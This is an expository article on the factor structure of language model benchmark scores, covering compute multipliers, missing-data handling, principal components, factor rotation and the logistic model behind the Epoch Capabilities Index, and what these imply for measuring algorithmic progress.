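# The factor structure of language model benchmark scores and what it implies for measuring algorithmic progress

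## Benchmarks, compute multipliers and the question of one number or several

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It can then answer questions, write code or solve mathematics problems. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000 general knowledge questions, GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has programming tasks. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, which is a reason to summarize its scores as one number for overall capability.

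Algorithmic progress here means the training compute that better methods save. If a single capability underlies all the benchmark scores, one figure for that saving should be enough. If there are several capabilities, methods may have improved faster for some than for others, and one figure would hide the difference.

### The table of scores

Most of the evidence starts from a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. Their raw table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) had scores. They then merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at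 least 8, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of cells filled. A stricter rule would have produced a much smaller table (53 by 53) with a little under half of its cells filled, and they think no single cutoff is best.

Which scores are missing depends partly on when the models and benchmarks were released. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a table of 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with 42% of the scores filled in. MMLU scores were available for 77% of the models, but SWE-bench Verified scores for only 21%. Recent benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out, and few people run the old, easy ones on recent models. Two models released several years apart may therefore share almost no benchmarks, so any comparison between them has to rely on models released in between.

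The available scores also don't all come from the same testing conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a model's score can move by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points when the testing software changes. A difference of a few points matters more when calculating compute savings than when ranking models, as explained below.

The research organisation Epoch AI condenses a table of this kind into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, in that it is meant to capture a broad capability that is useful across many tasks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe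 what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and models do not always rank in the same order on these. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

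### Training compute and the compute multiplier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute generally score higher. Researchers isolate this effect by comparing models within a family, which is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same method and data. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 are each a family. A larger model's advantage over a smaller one in the same family comes from compute, but a difference between families may come from compute, a better method, or both.

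The compute multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training compute an older method would need to match a newer method's result. If the older method needs 10 units of compute to reach a certain score and the newer one needs 2, the multiplier is 5. "Method" here includes the training data as well as the algorithms, and Anson Ho, in a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, thinks that better data may account for most of the saving in compute.

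A multiplier exists only if the old method can reach the score. Similarly, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the cost of having an AI agent reach a fixed score on a task is finite only if the model can reach that score. The multiplier may also change with the amount of compute. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

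Estimates of a typical year's progress are high and very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. This estimate uses the average capability gain from extra compute across the three LLaMA families. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. In a literature survey for Epoch AI, Ho found estimates from about 1.1 to 300 a year, including their error bars. His own guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

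Researchers can avoid benchmarks by measuring progress with pretraining loss, a single number that reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve after OpenAI had released its own. But pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Researchers still need benchmarks to measure those skills, and using several benchmarks may give them several multipliers.

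Dispersion is the spread in compute multipliers across benchmarks for the same improvement or the same period. In an August 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg found a clear case in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They fitted a curve to the training compute and scores of a developer's models, read off the compute at which the curve would reach the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the corresponding model without reasoning. For OpenAI's o1, compared with GPT-4o, the multiplier on GPQA Diamond was roughly 9. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a long allowance for reasoning, the multiplier was four times as high on Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning seemed to bring almost no improvement on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken.

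These differences between benchmarks cannot all be attributed to differences between skills. OpenAI's models had a larger multiplier on Mock AIME than on MATH, another mathematics benchmark, while the Claude models had a larger one on MATH. That reversal would be odd if reasoning had improved mathematics by a fixed amount. Reasoning models also use more compute when answering, so part of their gain is not a saving in training compute.

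### One year, two multipliers

The same year of progress could give a compute multiplier of 10 on mathematics benchmarks and 3 on knowledge benchmarks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that with the old methods, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points in mathematics and 5 in knowledge. A year later, better methods add 10 points in mathematics and 2.4 in knowledge with the same compute. The mathematics gain equals the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, so the multiplier is 10. The knowledge gain is 2.4/5, or 0.48, of the gain from a tenfold increase, so the multiplier is 10^0.48, or about 3.

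The gap between the multipliers of 3 and 10 could be measurement error. If the knowledge gain had been 5 points instead of 2.4, both multipliers would be 10. Changing the testing software can shift a score by more than this 2.6-point difference. When scores rise slowly with compute, a small error in the score causes a large error in the multiplier.

It could also come from the scoring scale. Epoch AI points out that models of quite different capability get similar scores when those scores are close to 0% or 100%. If scores on the knowledge benchmark were already near 100%, a year of real improvement could add only a couple of points. This wouldn't matter if someone had trained models with the old method at every size. A researcher could then find the old model with the same score as the new one, and equal scores stay equal however the scale is stretched. Usually no such model exists, so the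 researcher has to extend a curve beyond the largest model available, or convert points into compute at a constant rate, as the invented example does. The answer then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and Berg concede in their Epoch AI article that a very large multiplier may refer to a training run that could not happen because there isn't enough data.

The difference could also be real, and the year's new methods may have done more for mathematics than for knowledge. Ho and Berg suggest why this might happen. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, which gives a clear training signal, while creative writing is harder to grade. Developers have also put a great deal of effort into mathematics. Ho and Berg are not sure of this explanation, since some benchmarks that do not fit the description improved as well. If the difference is real, 10 and 3 are both correct,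 and an average of the two would mislead anyone forecasting either skill.

The correlations between benchmarks help to decide between these readings. If one quantity determines every score, a model built with the new method will tie on every benchmark with an old-method model that has the same amount of that quantity. The ratio of their training compute is then the same for every benchmark, and any dispersion for that pair of models must come from error or from the scale.

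With two or more quantities, the argument fails. The old-method model that ties with the new one in mathematics may be ahead of it in knowledge, so the multipliers for the two skills can differ. They can also be equal, even though the skills are distinct. In the invented example, extra compute raises mathematics and knowledge in the proportion of two to one. If the new methods had raised them in the same proportion, by 10 points and 5, the multiplier would have been 10 on both. Several dimensions of capability therefore make several multipliers possible, but finding out whether the multipliers have differed in practice requires data on compute as well as scores.

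### Positive correlations and a common cause

Benchmark scores correlate strongly. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, using a coefficient that is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Part of this agreement is due to the wide range of ability among the models. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

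Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people for more than a century. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolboys' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between music and telling tones apart to 0.83 between classics and French. Whichever subject he started from, the others ranked in much the same order by how strongly they correlated with it. French and mathematics, for instance, each correlated more strongly with classics than with English. A single shared quantity would produce such an order, because a subject that depends heavily on it will correlate more strongly with all the others. Spearman inferred a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" behind the results. His main series had only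 22 pupils, and he wrote that the principle needed far more evidence. Later studies supplied much more evidence of the positive correlations.

Spearman also found that closely related tasks shared something the general function did not cover. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair had in common overlapped by only about 74% with what the French pair had in common.

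A factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from how scores vary together, and a general factor is one on which all or nearly all the tests depend positively. Researchers can calculate a general factor from a table of scores, but finding one does not show that any single thing inside the test-taker produces the scores. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, accepted the regularity but rejected the capacity. He argued that if every test draws on many small, independent abilities, any two tests will share some of them, and a general factor will appear even though no general ability exists.

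With language models there are more ways for this to happen. Krakauer mentions that models share the Transformer design, that their training text overlaps, and that later models are better. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so models are not a random sample from a population in the way that schoolchildren roughly are. A company that adds compute, buys better data and works on mathematics in the same year will release a model that is better at everything, even if the improvements are unrelated.

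A statistical factor summarises the scores of existing models equally well whether the benchmarks correlate because of a common cause or because developers have improved different skills together. The explanation matters when someone applies one multiplier to a method that is not yet in the table, because they are assuming either that the method works on a common cause or that developers will keep improving the different skills together. A technique that helped only with mathematics would have a high multiplier there and a multiplier of 1 elsewhere, however strongly the benchmarks had correlated before.

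## How factors are extracted from a table of scores

Extracting factors takes several steps, and the choices made during them can change how many factors are found and how large the general factor looks. An invented table with two mathematics and two knowledge benchmarks can illustrate most of these effects. Benchmarks in the same subject correlate at 0.9, and benchmarks in different subjects correlate at 0.7.

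### Preparing the scores

Benchmarks come in different units. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a table made up mostly of percentages, but one column was a rating based on which of two models' work judges preferred. Researchers therefore usually standardise each benchmark:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A model with z = 1 on a benchmark scored one standard deviation above the average of the models in the table. Every benchmark now has a variance of 1, so those with more spread-out raw scores don't dominate the analysis.

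Some researchers first apply a logit transform, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. This stretches the compressed ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also corrected for guessing on multiple-choice questions by using ln((s − c)/(1 − s)), where c is the score a model would get by chance, such as 0.25 with four options. His factor models fitted the transformed scores better than the raw ones. The transform also magnifies errors near the ends of the scale. A one-point error changes the logit about 17 times as much between 98% and 99% as it does near 50%. The corrected formula is undefined for scores at or below chance.

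### Missing scores

The simplest way to deal with empty cells is to keep only the models that have every score, but this can discard most of the table. Only 96 of Zhu's 421 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Requiring five benchmarks cut Krakauer's 39 models to 19, and requiring six cut them to 9. The remaining models may also be unusual. Zhu's were the ones that someone had tested on the newer benchmarks of paid professional work.

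Another option is to compute each correlation from whichever models have both scores, as Krakauer did for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. Each correlation then describes a different group of models, so the correlations may be mutually inconsistent. For example, if two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with a third across the same models, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Correlations from different groups of models can fall below that minimum, and the next step may then produce a component with an impossible negative variance.

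Imputation means filling the empty cells with estimates. Suppose half of the models lack a score on one of the mathematics benchmarks, and the gaps are random. Filling them with the benchmark's average lowers its correlation with the other mathematics benchmark from 0.9 to 0.64, because the filled-in scores are all the same. This makes a general factor look weaker than it is. Predicting the missing scores from the other mathematics benchmark raises the correlation to 0.95, because the predictions fall exactly on a line, and so exaggerates the factor. Multiple imputation corrects the exaggeration by adding random scatter to the predictions. It also repeats the analysis many times, which shows how much the result depends on the filled cells. It still assumes that the missing scores follow the same pattern as the known ones, which is doubtful when a cell is empty because the benchmark did not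 exist when the model came out.

### Principal components

The researcher next computes R, the table of correlations between all pairs of benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. If w is the list of weights, the variance of the weighted sum is wᵀRw. Larger weights would increase this without limit, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The best weights satisfy the equation

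Rw = λw

Multiplying the correlation table by these weights only rescales them by a number λ, called the eigenvalue, which is also the component's variance. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, until there are as many components as benchmarks.

In the four-benchmark example, equal weights of 0.5 solve the equation. Each benchmark's correlations with all four, including itself, add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 3.3, so the eigenvalue is 3.3. The full set of components is:

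| Component | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Knowledge 1 | Knowledge 2 | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 82.5% |
| Contrast between subjects | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Difference within maths | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Difference within knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.1 | 2.5% |

The eigenvalues add up to 4 because there are four benchmarks, each with a variance of 1. The contrast is positive for models that are better at mathematics than at knowledge, relative to the other models, and negative for models that are better at knowledge. It accounts for only an eighth of the variance, but it captures all of the difference between the two subjects.

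### What the error term changes

Principal components cover all the variation in the scores, including variation that comes from the wording or answer format of a single benchmark. Factor analysis puts that part in a separate term. For each model it assumes

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of the model's standardised scores, f is its position on a small number of factors, L is the table of loadings, and e is a separate error for each benchmark. The errors are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another. Kearns points out that a principal component analysis that keeps only a few components is essentially the same model with e set to zero.

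Since the errors are uncorrelated, they add to the variance of each benchmark but not to the correlations between benchmarks. The model therefore implies

R = LΦLᵀ + Ψ

where Φ contains the correlations between the factors and Ψ contains the error variances. Researchers choose the loadings that bring the right-hand side closest to the observed correlations. Zhu did this by maximum likelihood, which picks the loadings that make the data most probable, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used an older technique, principal axis factoring.

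Suppose each benchmark in the example has an error variance of 0.1. Two factors then reproduce the correlations exactly. The general factor has a loading of 0.89 on every benchmark, and the contrast has loadings of 0.32 on mathematics benchmarks and −0.32 on knowledge benchmarks. The squares of these loadings are 0.8 and 0.1. Two benchmarks in the same subject therefore correlate at 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and two in different subjects at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

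The general factor now accounts for 80% of the total variance, compared with 82.5% for the general component. It accounts for 89% of the variance that the benchmarks share (0.8/0.9). Researchers report both kinds of percentage, so two published figures may differ even when the underlying correlations are the same.

In the factor model, error contributes a variance of 0.1 to every principal component, which is 3% of the general component's variance but 20% of the contrast's. A language model's position on the contrast is therefore much less certain than its general score.

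The error term can also include variation from a real skill. If the table had only one mathematics benchmark, factor analysis would count the part of its scores that is specific to mathematics as error, because no other benchmark would share that part. A skill can appear as a factor only if at least two benchmarks measure it.

### How many factors to keep

The Kaiser rule keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1. The rationale is that a component should account for more variance than a single benchmark. In the example, the rule keeps the general component and discards the contrast. If one model is half a standard deviation above average on both mathematics benchmarks and half a standard deviation below average on both knowledge benchmarks, and another model has the opposite profile, both have a general score of 0. The general component alone can't distinguish them, although their scores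 differ by a full standard deviation on every benchmark.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the Kaiser rule's fixed threshold of 1 with thresholds based on random data. Researchers generate many tables of the same size with no real correlations and compute their eigenvalues. They keep a component if its eigenvalue is higher than a chosen percentage, usually 95%, of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. This guards against chance correlations, which are large when there are few models. With nine models and six benchmarks, Krakauer found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. The Kaiser rule would have kept that component, but parallel analysis, with a threshold of 1.92, would not. For his most recent period he had four models and four benchmarks, too few for parallel analysis.

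Standard parallel analysis has trouble detecting a small dimension beneath a strong general factor. Random tables have no general factor, and their eigenvalues all approach 1 as the number of models grows. In the example, the general component takes up 3.3 of the total of 4, leaving 0.7 for the other three combined, so none of them could reach 1 however many models the table included.

One remedy is to subtract the error variance before computing the eigenvalues, for both the real table and the random ones. The eigenvalue of the contrast is then 0.4, and the random eigenvalues approach 0 as the number of models grows, so the method will detect the contrast if the table is large enough. In a very large table, however, even very small factors can exceed the random eigenvalues. In *semanticfa* (2026), this version of the method suggested ten factors for a personality questionnaire designed around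 five, possibly because there were 874,434 respondents.

Another remedy is to simulate tables that contain exactly one factor and check whether the real table's second eigenvalue is larger than those of the simulated tables. In the example, if there were only one factor and many models, the three smaller eigenvalues would each be about 0.23, so the contrast's eigenvalue of 0.5 stands out. *GENSTRAT* (2026) applied a test of this kind to the strength of 12 models in 50 games. The second factor had 16% of the variance, compared with 18% in the one-factor simulations, so it did not pass the test. But with so few models, the test could easily miss a real factor of modest size.

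All these versions treat the models as independent, but tables often include several variants of the same model. The leaderboard Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures. Counting variants as separate models makes the sample look larger than it is, which sets the threshold too low.

Researchers can also fit one factor, then two, then three, and measure how well each solution reproduces the correlations. Kearns gives conventional limits for three such fit indices:

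- The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model implies. It should be at most 0.10.
- The RMSEA measures the misfit relative to how many ways the model could have failed to fit. It should also be at most 0.10.
- The CFI measures the improvement over a model in which nothing correlates. It should be at least 0.90.

These criteria can disagree. In the example, one factor with equal loadings implies a correlation of 0.77 for every pair. The SRMR is then about 0.07, which is acceptable, even though the model omits the difference between the subjects. In a large sample, the CFI would be below 0.8 and the RMSEA above 0.4, and either value would be grounds for rejecting the model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used eight benchmarks. Its CFI supported three factors and one form of parallel analysis supported two, while the RMSEA did not meet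 its limit with any number of factors.

Fit indices are useless when there are too few benchmarks. Two unrestricted factors on four benchmarks have seven free loadings to match six correlations, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that there are two factors. Information criteria such as the BIC penalise each extra parameter, but they can still disagree with other methods. In Zhu's table, the BIC favoured four factors, while parallel analysis kept one.

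The Hull method selects the number of factors that best balances fit and complexity. It plots the fit of each solution against its number of parameters and picks the point where the gains in fit level off most sharply. This requires comparing a solution with one that has fewer factors and one that has more, and four benchmarks are too few to provide both. With few models, the fit values are noisy, and removing one model can move the bend in the curve.

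Researchers sometimes rely partly on judgement to choose the number of factors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), parallel analysis suggested 19. The researchers thought this was too many and compared solutions with five to nine factors, partly by how easy they were to interpret.

A more practical test is to hide some scores, fit the model to the rest and see how many factors predict the hidden scores best. In the example, the average of the other three benchmarks explains 70% of the variance in a hidden mathematics benchmark. Using the remaining mathematics benchmark and the two knowledge benchmarks as separate dimensions raises this to 82%, so the test detects the contrast that the Kaiser rule and standard parallel analysis discard. Zhu found a similar conflict in real data from 96 configurations. Parallel analysis kept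 only one factor, but with linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, several factors predicted hidden benchmarks better than a single average did. Tree-based methods gave the opposite result.

The result also depends on which scores the researcher hides. If both mathematics benchmarks in the example are hidden, the knowledge benchmarks explain only 52% of the variance in either, and adding factors can't improve the prediction because no remaining benchmark measures mathematics separately. Hiding random cells in a sparse table makes prediction look easier than it is, since the scores that are actually missing tend to belong to old models or new benchmarks. Keeping close relatives of a hidden model in the data also makes prediction look easier.

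### Rotation and names

Deciding to use two factors does not determine what they are, because any mixture of the two reproduces the correlations equally well as long as the loadings change to match. Choosing a mixture is called rotation.

In the example, one can define a mathematics skill as 0.943 times the general factor plus 0.333 times the contrast, and a knowledge skill as 0.943 times the general factor minus 0.333 times the contrast. Each benchmark then depends on only one skill, with a loading of 0.95. The correlation between the skills is 0.943² − 0.333², or about 0.78. This is higher than the observed correlation of 0.7 between benchmarks in different subjects because it excludes the benchmarks' measurement error, which dividing by 0.9 corrects for (0.7/0.9 = 0.78).

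| Description | Loadings of each maths benchmark | Loadings of each knowledge benchmark | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor and contrast | 0.89 and 0.32 | 0.89 and −0.32 | 0 |
| Two uncorrelated factors (varimax) | 0.86 and 0.41 | 0.41 and 0.86 | 0 |
| Two correlated skills (oblimin) | 0.95 and 0 | 0 and 0.95 | 0.78 |

Each row of this table implies the same six correlations. Varimax, which *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used, makes loadings as uneven as possible while keeping the factors uncorrelated. Zhu argues against using varimax on benchmark scores because it hides a general factor by splitting it between the other factors. In the example, each varimax factor accounts for half of the shared variance, although the general factor accounted for 89% before rotation. Oblimin allows the factors to correlate, so the general factor reappears as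 the correlation of 0.78 between the two skills.

A bifactor model has a general factor and a separate factor for each subject. Loadings of 0.84 on the general factor and 0.45 on the subject's own factor also reproduce the example, since their squares are 0.7 and 0.2. The general factor now accounts for 70% of the total variance instead of 80%, even though the data are the same.

All the solutions in the table are exploratory, which means the researcher lets every benchmark load on every factor and then picks a rotation. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which loadings are zero. If the mathematics benchmarks may load only on the mathematics skill, and the knowledge benchmarks only on the knowledge skill, these zeros fix the rotation. The model then has five unknowns (four loadings and the correlation between the two skills) to match six correlations between benchmarks,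 so it can fail to fit the data. A good fit doesn't rule out other models with different zeros.

A factor's sign is arbitrary, so Zhu chose each factor's sign so that higher values mean more capable models. The researcher names each factor last, based on which benchmarks have high loadings on it. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong. For example, if both mathematics benchmarks required whole-number answers and neither knowledge benchmark did, the "mathematics" factor could partly reflect skill with that answer format.

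### The logistic score model

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a model that works on the percentages directly. Ho and colleagues assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If D is 2 and α is 2, models with capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The step from 3 to 4 is as large as the others but adds only 10 points.

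Taking the logit of both sides gives αC − αD, which is a one-factor model with α as the loading. Unlike the methods above, this model can be fitted to incomplete rows without imputation. Ho and colleagues choose the values that minimise the squared errors over the scores they have. The scale is arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or double every C and D and halve every α. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This leaves 253 free parameters for 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter.

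With several dimensions, the model becomes

score = σ(α(K₁C₁ + K₂C₂ + … − D))

Each model now has several capabilities, and K₁, K₂ and so on are the benchmark's loadings on them. Strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, applied this formula to individual questions, where it gives the probability of a correct answer. They added a general capability that counts towards every question, as in a bifactor model. Their version predicted scores on hidden tasks better than a one-dimensional one. But they tested all 65 of their language models on every question. In a sparse table like the one Ho and colleagues used, a second dimension would add more than 200 parameters with no new scores to estimate them from.

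Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* uses a simpler method to produce separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. In the four-benchmark example, the model that is better at mathematics would get a higher mathematics score than general score. People choose the domains in advance, so this method cannot reveal a dimension nobody thought of. The domain scores can show that one developer's models are unusually strong in mathematics. They cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than other skills, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

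## How much of the variation one general factor explains

Across broad tables of language model scores, one general factor usually accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation. A simple formula links this share to the correlations between benchmarks. If n benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component's share of the total variance is

share = (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

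The number of benchmarks and their average correlation set a minimum for the share of variance that the first component explains, even if the individual correlations vary. With twelve benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.73, for example, the first component explains at least 75% of the variance.

### Analyses of large samples

Those numbers come from an early and detailed analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), which used scores from a public leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The 2024 journal version started with 3,862 models. Many were slight variants of one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing model names, until 591 were left. Looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results.

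Nine of their twelve tests consisted of MMLU questions, grouped by subjects such as law, health, history and algebra. The other three were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene) and WinoGrande (resolving an ambiguous sentence). All 66 pairwise correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99.

Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. Its Tucker-Lewis index, a measure of fit, was 0.814, below the target of 0.95. The model originally hypothesized, with four separate abilities beneath a general one, also failed because it produced negative error variances, which are impossible. The final model was a bifactor model, with a general factor for all twelve tests and a second factor for the knowledge and reading tests. To make it fit, the errors of three pairs of similar tests were also allowed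 to correlate. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the total variance. Because the model was revised in light of the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The published correlations average 0.73, but they differ between groups of tests. The seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense correlate with one another at 0.91 on average. The five mathematics tests average only 0.64 with one another, the same as their average correlation with the other seven. This explains why the second factor covered knowledge and reading, and why no mathematics factor appeared. Four of the mathematics tests had just 29 to 53 questions each, so chance errors probably lowered their correlations.

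Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence" because Gignac had argued earlier that language models may instead show "artificial achievement". On that view, an intelligence test has to present new problems, and success on material resembling the training data is closer to expertise. They also noted that their tests included no spatial tasks, which they would expect a measure of general intelligence to cover. They left open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement. For measuring progress, the distinction matters mainly when someone applies the factor to unfamiliar tasks, since expertise may not carry over to them.

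Newer models and harder benchmarks give a similar share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Parallel analysis again suggested one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 89% for GPQA Diamond and 59% for Humanity's Last Exam.

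The other 25% of the variation may not all be noise, because standard parallel analysis tends to miss small dimensions beneath a strong general factor. To be kept here, a second component would have had to explain more than two-fifths of the remaining variation.

One factor also dominates when models are tested in Danish. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested models on eight kinds of task, including answering questions from the Danish citizenship test, summarizing news and judging the sentiment of tweets. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance in scores.

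Epoch AI's rank correlations also imply a share of about this size. If 15 benchmarks all correlated at the overall median of 0.73, the first component would explain 75% of the variance. At 0.68, the median for benchmarks from different categories, it would still explain 70%. These are approximations, because rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between scores and some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. In its summary of the analysis, Epoch AI takes the pattern as a sign of "a common factor driving AI capabilities", but correlations alone cannot establish this.

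### A share of 95% in cybersecurity

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found a much higher share in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. They tested 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the first component explained 95.25% of the variance. They concluded that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along the same dimension.

Their description of the calculation suggests another interpretation. The table had a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardised the columns. A principal component analysis of such a table treats the models as the variables. The 95% would then mean that the models do badly on the same tasks, not that the same models are good at every task. Under standardised test conditions, every model scored below 10% on one task of identifying attack techniques and at least 85% on CyberMetric, a benchmark of cybersecurity knowledge.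 Differences in difficulty that large would make the models' columns correlate strongly even if each model had its own specialities.

The published scores support this interpretation. If one component explained 95% of the differences between models, the tasks would have to correlate at about 0.95 on average. But the models' standardised scores on CyberMetric correlate at only 0.28 with their scores on a task of identifying the type of software weakness that caused a vulnerability. Berriche and colleagues themselves found weak agreement within two pairs of tasks. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.29 for two tasks of rating how severe a vulnerability is and 0.24 for two tasks of identifying an attacker. The 95% therefore can't be compared with the shares from the other studies.

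### How well a single scale fits

The statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that each language model has a single underlying capability, so its fit tests how well one capability can account for benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues had scores for about a fifth of the combinations of language model and benchmark in their table. For each benchmark, they compared actual and predicted scores using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the benchmark's average score. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

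Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.86 across all scores. This figure is raised partly by differences between easy and hard benchmarks, which the difficulty parameters would capture however many capabilities the models had. The averages for individual benchmarks are similar, and they are closer to a measure of the general factor's share of variance. They are still somewhat too favourable, because the fit adjusts each model's capability to that model's own scores. With about seven scores per model, one adjustable number per model could account for roughly a seventh of the variation even in pure noise.

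The typical error over all the scores is about 10 percentage points. This is much smaller than the gap between 2023 and 2025 models on many benchmarks, but large for calculating compute multipliers, where a couple of points can change the answer from 3 to 10. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines that level off at 0% and 100%, which fitted as well as the S-shaped curves, with an R² of 0.87. The scores therefore provide little evidence about the shape of the curve, which partly determines the conversion into compute.

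A stronger test is whether the scale predicts something outside the table of benchmark scores. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, kept the rest for validation, and reported an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. Combining benchmarks helps, but newer models tend to have both higher capability and longer time horizons, so some of the agreement comes from comparing models of different ages.

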